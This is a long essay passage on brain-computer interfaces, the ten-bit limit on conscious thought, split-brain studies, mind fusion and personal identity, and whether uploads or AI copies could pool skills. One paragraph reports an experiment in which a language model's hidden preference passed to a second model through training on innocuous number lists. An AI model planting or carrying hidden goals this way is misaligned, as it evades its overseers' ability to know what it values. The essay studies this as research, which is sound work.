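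Implants have been less successful at restoring vision. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) called electrode implants in the retina "altogether unsuccessful", because everyone who had one was still legally blind and the main companies had gone out of business. That judgement now looks too harsh. Science Corporation, founded by former Neuralink staff, makes a chip with 378 light-sensitive pixels that sits under the retina and receives images from camera glasses. In a trial published in October 2025, 32 people who had lost their central vision to macular degeneration completed a year with the chip, and 26 of them could read at least two more lines of an eye chart.

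The chip's signals are processed by surviving cells in the retina before they reach the brain. An implant in the visual cortex would lack this processing. Like the chip, it would supply only a picture, not the training that lets a surgeon interpret an X-ray.

### What the companies plan

Neuralink's founder, Elon Musk, has long said that the company's purpose is to let people be "symbiotic with AI". In January 2026 he announced a new version of the implant and a device called Blindsight, meant to restore vision, as LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants* reports. Neuralink also received a patent in November for a more unusual design. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a layer of neurons that technicians would grow outside the body and lay on the surface of the cortex. The neurons would grow into the brain,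 and the device would read them with a camera or electrodes and write to them with light. This would avoid pushing threads through brain tissue, and living connections might reach more cells than wires can. Two of the twelve inventors, Max Hodak and Alan Mardinly, left to found Science Corporation, which has been developing an interface of this type. Getting a patent does not require showing that the design works in people.

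Other companies want to avoid open surgery, or even any brain implant. Merge Labs raised $252 million in January 2026 from OpenAI and others. According to Sourcery's *Merge Labs Raises $252M from OpenAI, Bain, & Gabe Newell*, the company is combining ultrasound with specially designed molecules to reach far more neurons than electrodes can, without putting hardware into brain tissue. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes its long-term mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence" and says such interfaces will offer new ways to communicate and learn.

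Bridge Neurotech, which has raised $13.5 million, also plans to read the brain by ultrasound (Constantin, 2026, *‘The pieces are finally in place’*). Ultrasound usually detects brain activity through changes in blood flow, which lag a second or more behind the neurons, so it may suit slow signals better than speech. In China, Gestala is starting with ultrasound treatment for chronic pain and hopes for approval in 2028. Subsense wants people to inhale nanoparticles through the nose. Its adviser is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has predicted for decades that people will merge with machines (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*).

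Some of these methods may well reach more neurons than electrodes do. But none of the companies has described how it would find a skill in one brain, or in an AI, and build it into another brain. They mostly use "bandwidth" to mean the number of neurons they can read from or stimulate, and it's not obvious that reaching more neurons would make anyone more capable.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, think connecting a human brain to a machine would make very little difference. They collected measurements of how fast people do all kinds of things and converted them into bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that one can think of the result as the number of yes-or-no decisions a person can make in a second.

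A very good typist manages 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so typing comes to 10 bits a second. Typing might be slow because fingers are slow, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks where the fingers matter less. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studies it for about 5.5 seconds first. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he takes in

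65 bits ÷ 5.5 seconds ≈ 12 bits per second

The best memoriser of shuffled cards took in about 18 bits a second, and a professional player of the video game StarCraft works at about 10. The senses collect around a billion bits a second, about a hundred million times as much. Zheng and Meister call this ratio perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science.

"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" calls the belief that our inner life is much richer than anything we can express the "Musk illusion". We think one thing at a time, but because we could think any of a thousand things in the next second, it feels as though we could think them all at once. The paper predicts that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, however many electrodes connected them, and that he could use a telephone instead.

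The same conversion, with five characters to a word, puts the implants in perspective.

| Activity | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting decoded from an implant (2021) | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Text from a Neuralink implant (January 2026) | 40 words a minute | 3.3 |
| Speech decoded from an implant (2023) | 62 words a minute | 5.2 |
| Expert typing | 120 words a minute | 10 |
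| Speech at a lecturer's pace | 160 words a minute | 13 |

The last figure is a third of the 39 bits a second that Coupé's team found for speech. Most of the difference comes from how one measures the predictability of speech. Coupé's team measured how hard each syllable is to guess from the one before it, but a listener who knows the topic and the sentence so far can guess much better. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to make these guesses and also got about 13 bits a second for ordinary conversation. Zheng and Meister's list includes a few faster activities, such as reading at 28 to 45 bits a second, so "10" is best read as "somewhere between 5 and 50". That is still far less than the million bits a second that Neuralink's radio can already send.

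### Replies to Zheng and Meister

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and said that including these would give a vastly higher rate. For conscious tasks, though, he called the argument "pretty airtight". He and a colleague have since made the same distinction in a published comment, which *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises. The distinction matters for robotic limbs, which need some of those unconscious signals to move gracefully. It is less helpful to Musk's aim of speeding up conscious thought. Another neuroscientist, Anthony Zador, suggested to Scientific American that neural engineering may be unable to get round the limit.

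Matt Angle, who has an interest in the matter because he runs the implant company Paradromics, makes a different reply in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He accepts that people decide slowly but denies that a crude interface would therefore be enough. A decoder may need detailed recordings from a great many neurons to recover one slow decision, just as a speed camera needs a sharp photograph to read a plate number that takes only a few bytes to store.

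Angle also thinks the figure leaves out most of what people care about. He imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right when it shows a dog. Each picture calls for a decision worth one bit. A paralysed player could send that bit to a robot and get the same score, but would miss the throwing, which is the fun of it. Just describing the position of 14 main joints, with ten possible positions each and ten updates a second, takes

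14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

People who want to see their children's faces again won't be satisfied with a voice that describes them. This is a good reason to build better implants, and Zheng and Meister seem to overlook it when they advise that most patients could just talk to their machines. But Angle is defending richer experience, and he grants that the slow rate of human decisions seems to undermine the idea that an interface would free a fast mind from a slow body.

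Jiang points out that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies on tasks with a fixed set of answers, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans in the brain that is never expressed. Jiang doubts that such a stream would be orders of magnitude faster, since brains evolved to control bodies that move at a certain speed, and the rhythms of brain activity have stayed much the same across mammals whose brains differ in size by a factor of thousands. Even if an implant found more words in the brain, many of them would be words the person had considered and rejected, and someone would have to take the time to confirm which ones the person meant.

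However, an AI can help a person do more with each bit. Ten bits are enough to choose one of 1,024 options. If the AI prepares good options, a person who picks one every second could direct a great deal of work, much as a manager does by approving proposals. This needs no surgery, but the person would understand the details of the work little better than before.

The limit is a bigger problem for Neuralink++ when it sends information into the brain than when it reads information out. Suppose a person's AI runs a thousand copies that each write 3,000 words of reasoning an hour, or 3 million words in total. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would get through 15,000 of them, or half a percent. An implant that delivered words at reading speed would not raise that share, and a faster one wouldn't help much if the limit lies in the brain's own thinking. Zheng and Meister expect that people will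 one day have to stay away from roads built for machines that think at thousands of bits a second, as snails should stay off a highway. For a person to understand everything the AI understood, engineers would have to change how the brain thinks, not just improve the connection to it.

### Reading intentions, supplying information and installing a skill

The ten-bit limit doesn't settle whether an implant could teach someone a skill, because a skill might not have to pass through conscious thought. On Zheng and Meister's figures, the amount of data would not be the difficulty. A person who practised for 10,000 hours and took in 10 bits every second would take in

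10,000 × 3,600 × 10 = 360 million bits

or 45 megabytes. If Neuralink's radio worked as well in the other direction, it could deliver that in six minutes. Sauerbrei's unconscious signals would make the total larger, perhaps much larger for a skill like tennis. But even a thousand times as much would take only about four days. The trouble is that nobody knows what to send. The 45 megabytes describe what a learner saw and did, and the learner's brain turned this into changed connections by a process that researchers can't yet carry out from outside.

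Progress in reading intentions is therefore little evidence about whether implants could install skills. Arbaugh's implant detects that he wants to move a chess piece, but it does not improve his chess. Supplying information is closer to what Neuralink++ requires. An implant that put a chess engine's best move into his head would let him win games, as would a friend whispering the moves to him, but without the engine he would play as before. To gain what one copy of an AI can get from another, he would need an implant that changed his brain so that he found such moves himself.

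Jiang argues that bodily skills can't be installed in this way, partly because they have to fit the learner's own body, like the taxi driver's habits. Riding a bicycle also involves balance, vision and the behaviour of the bicycle itself, and a learner learns to coordinate them by wobbling and recovering. On this view, an interface might speed up practice by giving better feedback, but some practice would still be necessary. The argument is strong for skills like cycling but weaker for work like tax advice, which relies more on facts and abstract concepts. Jiang deliberately leaves open whether one could write these into a brain, and they make up much of the work that Patel wants AI copies to learn.

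Experiments with monkeys suggest that an interface can lead a brain to produce new patterns of activity, but that the brain gets there through practice. In 2014 Patrick Sadtler and colleagues had monkeys move a cursor with activity in their motor cortex, then changed the decoder so that the old activity moved the cursor the wrong way. If the new decoder needed only combinations of firing that the monkeys' neurons already produced, the monkeys adjusted within hours. If it needed new combinations, they mostly failed that day. The same group later found that monkeys could learn new combinations when they practised with such a decoder for several days and were rewarded for gradual progress.

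Kazuhisa Shibata and colleagues did something similar with people in 2011. Volunteers lay in a scanner and tried, by any mental effort they liked, to make a disc on a screen grow. The disc grew when activity in their visual cortex resembled the response to stripes at a certain angle. After several days they had become better at recognising stripes at that angle, without having seen any during the training or knowing what they were practising. This is the closest anyone has come to putting a skill into a human brain through an interface, and it took days to produce a slight improvement in seeing one kind of pattern. The researchers also knew which activity to reward because the volunteers' brains already produced it whenever they saw such stripes, whereas a scan of someone who has never studied tax law would contain no example of the activity needed to teach it.

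Sotala and Valpola propose an artificial extension of the brain, the exocortex, and try to avoid this difficulty by having the brain and the device learn from each other over a long time. This too would be learning by practice, at least for the first person to do it.

### Merging with machines by relying on them

Some philosophers would say that people don't need brain surgery to merge with machines, because they already think with them. Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the classic argument in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. On their view, if we say that Inga believed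 the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, we should say the same of Otto, and insisting that a belief must be inside the head is only prejudice.

Clark and Chalmers didn't count every tool as part of the mind. They counted Otto's notebook because he always has it with him, finds what he wants in it easily and trusts it automatically. They added, as a more tentative reason, that he had consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down.

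Clark applied the idea to today's AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that human beings naturally build hybrid systems out of brains and tools, and that people who fear AI will make humans stupid often overlook this. One of his examples is Go, where human players began to make more original moves after AI programs beat the best of them. He also thinks people will need to learn when to trust such tools and when to check them.

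If Clark is right, a bookkeeper with a good AI model has already merged with it to some extent, and may be able to draft a contract she couldn't have drafted alone. This is useful, since her client gets a contract and she may explain the client's business to the AI better than a lawyer would have. But she has never understood the liability clause the AI wrote, whereas Otto once knew everything in his notebook. If the clause contains a mistake, she probably won't see it. She is in much the same position as the person in Sutskever's story who reads the short report and says to keep it up, except that Clark might call her and the AI a single thinker.

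Even if we count the bookkeeper and the model as a single thinker that can draft contracts, the bookkeeper herself still can't, and any of her rivals can form the same kind of partnership with another copy of the model. She contributes her knowledge of the client, her judgement about what the client wants, and her willingness to answer for the result. Those may be worth paying for, but they aren't skill at drafting contracts. The Go players are a better example of people gaining a lasting skill from a machine. They studied the programs' games, tried the moves themselves and lost many games along the way, and afterwards they could play the new moves without the computer.

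## When two connected minds would become one

The Go players had to practise the new moves because they and the programs remained separate. If two players could become one mind, neither would have to teach the other. Sotala and Valpola describe how minds might join through what they call coalescence, which ranges from an occasional exchange of information between two brains to complete fusion. They leave out most of the engineering and argue only that fusion is possible in principle.

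### Two ways to join brains

The more direct way is to connect two brains the way the corpus callosum, a thick band of nerve fibres, connects the left and right halves of one brain. Sotala and Valpola say the corpus callosum has 200 to 250 million fibres and think that joining two people would take a similar number, or at least millions. The implant they cited in 2012 had 96 electrodes. Neuralink's has 1,024, so a million connections would take about a thousand Neuralink implants.

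They also think a brain can support only one conscious train of thought at a time, so two people joined like this would share one. If someone then cut the link, there would be two minds again. An accountant who had been fused with a nurse for a month would keep only the nursing her own brain had learned in that time.

Sotala and Valpola therefore prefer the exocortex, a device that would work like the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Once each person's brain and device had learned to work together, which might take months or years, people could connect their devices to one another. With a standard interface, two strangers could link up at their first meeting, much as two strangers who know French can talk right away. An exocortex might also run several trains of thought without interference between them. They would all use the same stored connections, so anything learned in one would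 be available to the others.

This is close to Patel's hive mind model, and it may have the same difficulty. If all the trains of thought changed one set of connections from moment to moment, they would resemble copies that train together, which works well. But each person's own brain would also go on learning separately. Sotala and Valpola say that one would need to combine the changes but don't explain how. The experiments with merged models show how easily such changes can interfere with one another.

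### What the exocortex assumes

The proposal depends above all on a common cortical algorithm, a single method that every part of the cortex uses, with small variations, for sight, hearing, language and other functions. If such an algorithm exists, engineers need to reproduce only that. Sotala and Valpola point to experiments that redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of young animals into the part of the brain that normally processes sound, which then responded to sights. They also cite mice that received a gene for an extra light-sensitive pigment and learned to see colours that mice normally can't.

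Later research gives this idea only partial support. In the ferrets whose vision was redirected to the hearing cortex, the map of the visual world that formed there was less orderly than a normal one. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues sorted neurons from two areas of mouse cortex into 133 types by the genes they used. The two areas shared nearly all the types that quieten other neurons, but most types that excite other neurons appeared in only one area. Tamar Makin and John Krakauer reviewed ten classic studies of brain reorganisation in 2023 and argued that brain areas seldom take on a new job and mostly strengthen weak abilities they already had. A general-purpose exocortex might therefore do a bit of everything for a person's cortex, but rather badly, until someone adapted it to each area.

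The second assumption is that scientists understand attention well enough to let a device take part in it. Sotala and Valpola use a theory called biased competition, in which each area of the cortex could represent many different things and signals from other areas influence which one it represents. When you look for a friend in a crowd, these signals lead most areas to represent the friend. An exocortex with enough connections to influence the cortex in this way, and to be influenced in return, would become part of the same process.

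The theory is a good account of attention, but it doesn't settle what makes a consciousness one rather than two. The main theories conflict on that question, as de Haan, Corballis and colleagues explain in *Split-Brain* (2020). Two of them, global workspace theory and integrated information theory, imply that if the halves of a brain barely communicate, each has its own consciousness. Under a third, recurrent processing theory, one mind could experience things that its brain never brings together. In 2025, supporters of the first two theories published an experiment with 256 people that they had jointly designed to decide between them, and the results contradicted some predictions of each. So nobody yet knows what an exocortex would have to do to share a person's consciousness.

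The third assumption matters most for pooling skills. Sotala and Valpola think the cortex already moves memories from place to place, so knowledge would gradually spread into the device without anyone having to locate it. New memories depend at first on the hippocampus and later mainly on the cortex. However, Takashi Kitamura and colleagues found in 2017 that in mice, the cortical cells that later held a fear memory were already part of it on the day of learning. Those cells matured over the following weeks while the cells in the hippocampus fell silent. If memory usually works this way, memories don't move from place to place. A device fitted to a nurse at forty might help store what she learned from then on, but it wouldn't contain her earlier training.

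### How much connection makes one mind

Surgeons occasionally cut the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain, to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading between them. Each half sees the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left half speaks. Experimenters can therefore address one half at a time. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when the right half of such a patient's brain sees the word "hot" and the left half sees "dog". The patient says "dog" and draws a fire with his left hand, but doesn't combine the words into "hot dog". *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) describes a boy who was asked what he wanted to be, and the left half of his brain chose draftsman while the right half chose racing driver.

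Sotala and Valpola expect fusing two minds to be split-brain surgery in reverse. Researchers disagree about whether the surgery turns one mind into two. Patients say they feel unchanged, and outside the laboratory they behave much like anyone else. De Haan and colleagues, who include people on both sides of this dispute, list several things the separated halves of the brain still do together. Patients can report a flash of light anywhere in view, in words or with either hand. They can also tell whether two sloping lines, one on each side, would meet if extended.

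In *Split brain*, Yair Pinto and colleagues (2017) tested two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. Neither could compare pictures across the two sides, but both recognised objects anywhere in view far better than chance, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words. This held even on trials where they felt sure of what they had seen. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves a single conscious person. Another patient, in *Visual integration across fixation*, was very poor at matching pictures across the two sides, though he felt confident about his answers. He could combine the two sides when the task forced him to go slowly, step by step.

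Critics reply that two minds can look like one if they signal to each other. One half might move the eyes slightly, and the other half would feel it. One patient learned to signal openly. His right half saw a digit, his left half guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until the guess was correct. This looks like a conversation between two minds, but it could also be one mind helping itself to find a word. De Haan and colleagues think the evidence isn't yet enough to tell whether such patients have one mind or two. They suggest asking each half to freely choose something to imagine at the same moment, and reading both choices from brain scans. Unrelated choices would be good reason to think that two minds had made them.

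In 2025, Bekir and colleagues reported on a patient whose surgeon had to stop early and left about a centimetre of fibres uncut at the back. They compared him with three patients whose cut was complete. The table shows how many answers the patients got right on some of the tests. Only the task in the last row can be done entirely by one half of the brain.

| Test | Patient with 1 cm left | Complete cut, NR | Complete cut, TJ | Complete cut, LJ |
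|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count fingers seen by the right half | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | |
| Show on one hand where the other felt a touch | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object held in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Show on the same hand where it felt a touch | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |

The patient TJ insisted that she felt nothing in her left hand, though she could point with that hand to where someone had touched it. When her right hand failed to arrange coloured blocks into patterns, she said something was wrong with her eyes, but her left hand then made most of the patterns easily. These results support the classic picture over that of Pinto and colleagues.

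The man with a centimetre of fibres had no such trouble. Santander, Bekir and colleagues had expected the halves of his brain to share what he saw but not what he touched, because the fibres at the back mainly serve vision. They scanned his brain and found the usual coordination between its halves (*Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*). If fibres are spread evenly along a corpus callosum seven to ten centimetres long, one centimetre would contain roughly 25 to 36 million of them. He may need fewer than that, but the researchers don't know whether there is a critical number, according to *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025).

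He is only one man, and he completed few trials. His brain had probably found new routes by the time he was tested, six years after his operation, since other patients with a similar remnant still had some difficulties when tested within months of theirs. Brain scans can also mislead. Some networks seem coordinated even after a complete cut, and researchers presenting to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society set out to learn whether activity in the two halves matches only because both receive the same input, as it might in two strangers watching the same film.

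The result is somewhat encouraging for Sotala and Valpola, since it suggests that perhaps a tenth of the fibres would be enough. But the two halves of this man's brain had worked together for 22 years before the surgery, so the remaining fibres only had to maintain coordination that already existed. Bekir and colleagues note that people born without a corpus callosum often show none of the split-brain symptoms, presumably because their brains developed other routes between the two halves. How the two sides developed seems to matter at least as much as the number of fibres between them, and the brains of two adults have developed entirely separately.

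### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, conjoined twins from British Columbia, have a shared past. They were born in 2006 joined at the head, and scans show a thin band of tissue between their brains. The New York Times' *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind* reports that their neurosurgeon believes this band links one girl's thalamus, which relays most signals from the senses, to the other's.

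Most of the evidence about what passes across this bridge comes from newspaper reporters and television documentary makers, who choose striking moments. Cochrane (2020), in *A case of shared consciousness*, found no peer-reviewed study of the twins. The table sorts the main claims.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A band of tissue connects the two brains | Medical scans |
| Each brain handles signals from some of the other twin's limbs | Scans, as a documentary described them |
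| Each can report what the other sees and where someone touches her | Informal demonstrations on film |
| Krista tastes and dislikes the ketchup that Tatiana eats | Family anecdote |
| When one is angry or happy, so is the other | Their mother's account |
| They talk to each other silently | The twins' own account |

Cochrane suggests a test of the last claim. The twins would silently agree on a number between one and a thousand and then say it together. If they had no way to communicate and no favourite numbers, they would match three times in a row once in a billion attempts.

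Even if every story is true, the twins seem to be two linked minds rather than one fused mind, although the bridge between their brains has been there since before birth. Each says "I", they have different tastes and personalities, they quarrel, and one can sleep while the other is awake. After a sledging accident in which Tatiana hurt her buttock, Krista said she had felt it but it hadn't hurt her.

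Cochrane asks whether Krista and Tatiana ever share a single experience or only have two similar ones. He thinks they probably do share some pains. A pain signal from Krista's arm passes through several stages in her brain before it reaches Tatiana's, and he argues that we experience things where the brain processes them. The early stages would then be one event that belongs to both girls. Others think a signal becomes conscious only through its effects across the rest of the brain, and those effects would be separate in each girl. Cochrane answers that the brain would have no reason to make a second copy of the signal. This answer seems weak, since brains duplicate a lot of information, and the visual cortex alone contains many maps of the same scene.

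A link could also run one way. In *Mindmelding*, William Hirstein imagines branching the fibres from one person's temporal lobes, which help recognise things, and connecting them to another person's prefrontal lobes, which help plan and decide. The second person might then experience what the first perceives while still making all her own decisions. If she were linked to a surgeon, for example, she would see an X-ray as the surgeon does while the surgeon was looking at it.

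### Whether Albert and Bob would survive

Sotala and Valpola call their imaginary couple Albert and Bob, and the mind that results from fusing them Albob. Albob remembers Albert's wedding and Bob's, and feels that he was the groom at both. It is harder to say whether Albert is still alive. Suppose that Albert is the same person as Albob, and that Bob is too:

Albert = Albob and Bob = Albob, so Albert = Bob

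But Albert and Bob were two people, so one of these claims has to go.

Many philosophers hold that a person survives as long as someone later has the right psychological links to them, such as their memories, character and intentions. Albob has such links to both Albert and Bob. On David Lewis's view, both can survive, because two people can share part of their lives just as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac and still be two roads. Albert and Bob would both be there in Albob, although it would be hard to tell that there were two people.

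Other versions of the theory add a uniqueness condition, under which Albert survives only if nobody else has an equal claim to be the later person. Then neither man survives, and Albob is somebody new. Oddly, this means Albert would have survived if the procedure had failed to carry over Bob's memories, so his survival depends on what happens to another man's mind.

Derek Parfit thought that we worry too much about this question. On his view, Albert should care about how much of his psychology continues and how closely it resembles what he has now, and both are matters of degree. In 1971 Parfit remarked that if a socialist who loves Wagner fused with a conservative who hates him, the result would be a tone-deaf floating voter. How much Albert would lose by fusing depends on how different the other person is from him, and could range from a little to nearly everything.

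On bodily views, by contrast, a person is a living human animal. If a cable joins two brains, there are still two animals, so Albert and Bob both survive, even if they have only one mind between them. Surviving in this sense would be little comfort to Albert if he could no longer tell which of the two he was.

Zohny and Savulescu add that speed may matter. If Albert changes a little each month, each stage of him is closely connected to the last, and he may survive the way a child survives into old age. If the whole change happens in an afternoon, they call it a kind of death, in which a new mind replaces the old ones. Parfit's approach seems the most useful for someone who has to decide, because Albert can ask what he would keep without relying on a rule about counting.

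### Taking the skill and leaving the aims

Most of this trouble goes away if Albert only wants to learn Bob's trade. Under every theory above, the taxi driver's brother survives suddenly gaining the ability to park. Sotala and Valpola hope that people could exchange skills and memories without exchanging desires, but they list this as an open question, and for some skills it may be impossible. A good nurse notices pain quickly partly because she wants to relieve it. Someone who received her ability to notice pain without her desire to relieve it might be a worse nurse, and someone who received both would change in a way his friends would notice.

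Research on AI offers some evidence that skills and aims can be transferred together. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues made a language model favour owls, had it write long lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The lists never mentioned owls, but when asked for its favourite animal, the second model named the owl about 60% of the time, up from about 12% before the training. The effect depended on both models starting from the same or nearly the same weights. Copies that pool what they have learned meet that condition, so Sutton's fear of taking in hidden goals along with a skill has some basis.

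A large exchange of memories or skills might also raise the problem of Albob for people, though borrowing one skill does not. Sotala and Valpola compare such an exchange to the way bacteria pick up useful genes from one another, whatever their source. People who took in thousands of memories from other lives might end up with nearly the same knowledge and differ only in their basic aims.

### Whether AI copies are one mind or many

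It is tempting to call copies of an AI model one mind because they share their weights, but the split-brain experiments ask about something else, namely whether what reaches one part is available to another. Bekir and colleagues measure this with a disconnection score:

score = share of right answers when the same half receives and answers − share when the other half answers

For TJ's sense of touch, this is 26 ÷ 26 − 4 ÷ 30, or about 0.87. Suppose someone tells one copy of a model a secret number from 1 to 100, then asks a second copy for it. The first copy would always answer correctly, and the second would guess correctly 1% of the time, so the score is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. By this measure, two copies in separate conversations are further apart than the halves of TJ's brain.

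If the first copy writes the number in a shared file, the score drops to zero. But it would also drop to zero for two clerks who shared a notebook, and nobody thinks they have one mind. Two minds that communicate well can look like one from outside, and the signals between split-brain halves create the same difficulty for Pinto and colleagues.

A steady exchange of activations would be stronger evidence. Running one copy of a large model often takes several chips, which pass activations to one another at every layer. We don't count the chips as separate minds, for much the same reason we don't count the two halves of a healthy brain as two minds. If separate copies exchanged activations this constantly and could interpret them, it would be reasonable to say that the copies had fused.

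The free-choice test that de Haan and colleagues propose would not work on AI copies. It assumes that agreement requires communication, which is a fair assumption about people. But two copies given the same question may choose the same number without any contact, because they have the same weights. They may also choose different numbers, because most systems pick words partly at random, and even one copy asked twice could give different answers.

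Theories of survival don't give a single count either. A bodily view would presumably count hardware, but one set of weights on one group of chips can produce thousands of replies at once, and a company can move a conversation to other chips halfway through. A psychological view would look at memory and character. The copies have the same character and long-term knowledge, but each has its own memory of its task. They are rather like the mind that Sotala and Valpola hope to build with an exocortex, which would have many trains of thought and one store of knowledge, except that today's copies don't add to the store as they work.

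So copies seem best described as many minds in their current work, with one shared store of skills. Patel's argument depends only on that shared store. None of these tests can show whether copies experience anything.

### Reasons to merge and reasons to refuse

People might want more than skills from a merger. Sotala and Valpola mention lovers who fuse as an expression of loyalty, and people with a weak visual imagination who want to know what a strong one is like. Sotala and Valpola also expect fusion to help people cooperate. In a large group, each member is tempted to leave the work to the others, and allies may betray one another. Two people who had become one would have a single set of aims, so they would have no reason to do either.

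John Danaher and Steve Petersen went further in 2021 with "In Defence of the Hivemind Society". They argue that a hivemind could be a good way for conscious beings to live, and that we shouldn't dismiss it just because it offends the values of people who have always lived as individuals. They are right that horror films are a poor guide here. But people who joined a hivemind would give up the separate mind they would need to judge whether joining had been worth it.

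In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider argues that people who merge with AI may be killing themselves without knowing it, and so may not survive to enjoy the benefits. If a person is her brain, then replacing enough of it ends her life. If she is instead the pattern of her thoughts, an enhancement that changes the pattern radically enough may also end her life. Since nobody knows which theory of the self is correct, Schneider advises caution. Her argument has less force against a small implant, or against learning one skill, than against fusion.

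Even a partial merger would take away much of people's privacy. Albert's friends have told him secrets, and if Bob can remember them, Albert has broken his word without saying anything. Matthews (2023), in *Hive and Distributed Mind*, surveys group minds in science fiction and favours what programmers call loose coupling, in which minds exchange particular things through an agreed interface and keep the rest protected. He compares it to a telephone that can be set to "do not disturb". Minds linked in this way could still pool their skills.

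One partner might also come to dominate the other. Zohny and Savulescu imagine a woman whose boyfriend stimulates her brain to make her feel more attached whenever she begins to doubt the relationship, and she believes the feeling is her own. They point out that such abuse might be easier to prove than ordinary abuse, because the law could require the device to keep a record. Sotala and Valpola worry about sabotage on a larger scale, where an enemy prepares a mind with false beliefs or hidden aims and offers it for fusion. In their milder example, two communists fuse happily and then find that one was a Leninist and the other a Maoist.

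Consent is hard to give in advance, because the person who agrees to a merger can't know what the merged person will value. Albert could leave written instructions to end the merger if his values changed too much, but if they did, Albob might like his new life and want to tear up the instructions. Zohny and Savulescu admit that such documents don't solve the problem. They still think ordinary medical ethics can handle most cases, since a doctor has either two patients with separate interests or, after complete fusion, one patient. In their hardest case, a couple is fused all week except for a few hours, and during those hours both people refuse the antidepressant that their merged self wants.

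David Lyreskog and colleagues, including Zohny and Savulescu, argued in 2023 that existing ideas of collective responsibility don't fit minds linked by technology. When a committee makes a bad decision, we can ask how each member voted, but if three linked surgeons make a fatal cut, they may not have made individual decisions. Sotala and Valpola raise similar questions about contracts. It isn't clear whether Albob owes Bob's debts, or which man is bound by a promise Albob made before they separated.

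People might also merge because they would otherwise struggle to find work. If merged workers were much more productive, employers would prefer them, and Sotala and Valpola ask whether governments should restrict merging to protect people who don't merge. They doubt that a ban would hold if the advantages were large and merging were hard to detect. Workers would face the most pressure to share skills, since employers pay for those, and less pressure to fuse completely, since the employer would then be paying for two bodies with one mind that can attend to only one thing at a time.

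## Whether uploaded people could pool their skills

Workers might be able to share their skills without fusing if their minds ran as software. Such uploads don't exist, but they make a useful test case because they would be organised like a human brain and stored like an AI model. If uploads could pool their skills easily, then the only thing stopping people is that they are made of living cells; otherwise, part of the obstacle is the way a human mind is organised.

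### What changes when a brain becomes a file

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) describes a gradual way to upload someone. A tiny device attaches itself to a neuron, learns to do what the neuron does and takes its place. It then repeats this with the next neuron, until a computer is running the whole brain. If every replacement is exact, the person behaves the same throughout. Chalmers argues that it would be strange for consciousness to disappear when one more neuron was replaced, or to fade while the person kept insisting that nothing had changed. He concludes that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. His argument assumes that a computer can reproduce what a neuron does, which some people deny. He is also unsure whether the upload would be the same person.

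Suppose the person in the thought experiment is a surgeon. Because the replacements are exact, her skill is still as mixed up with her other abilities as it was before. But anyone who has the file can now save her, copy her, pause her or run her faster. They can also read the strength of any connection and set it to any value. If she later learns another trade, they can subtract her connection strengths before the training from those afterwards, which nobody can do with a biological brain.

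| What helps with pooling | Living people | Copies of one upload | Uploads of different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the connections | Only in small pieces of dead tissue | Yes | Yes |
| Comparing a brain with itself before training | No | Yes, for training after the upload | Yes, for training after the upload |
| Setting a chosen connection to a chosen strength | No | Yes | Yes |
| A common starting point | No | Yes | No |

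Biology prevents people from reading or writing a skill directly, but that doesn't explain why two sets of learned changes might fail to work together in one brain.

### The surgeon and the lawyer

Suppose an upload called Clara makes two copies of herself. One spends a year learning surgery while the other learns law. Someone then wants a single Clara who can do both.

Nobody had to understand Clara's brain to make the copies. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson compares uploading to moving a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works. Combining two versions is harder. If two programmers edit separate copies of the same program for a year, both versions may run well but the combination may crash.

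Because the copies started with the same connections C, one could try the formula that engineers use for AI copies:

merged Clara = C + λ × (changes from surgery + changes from law)

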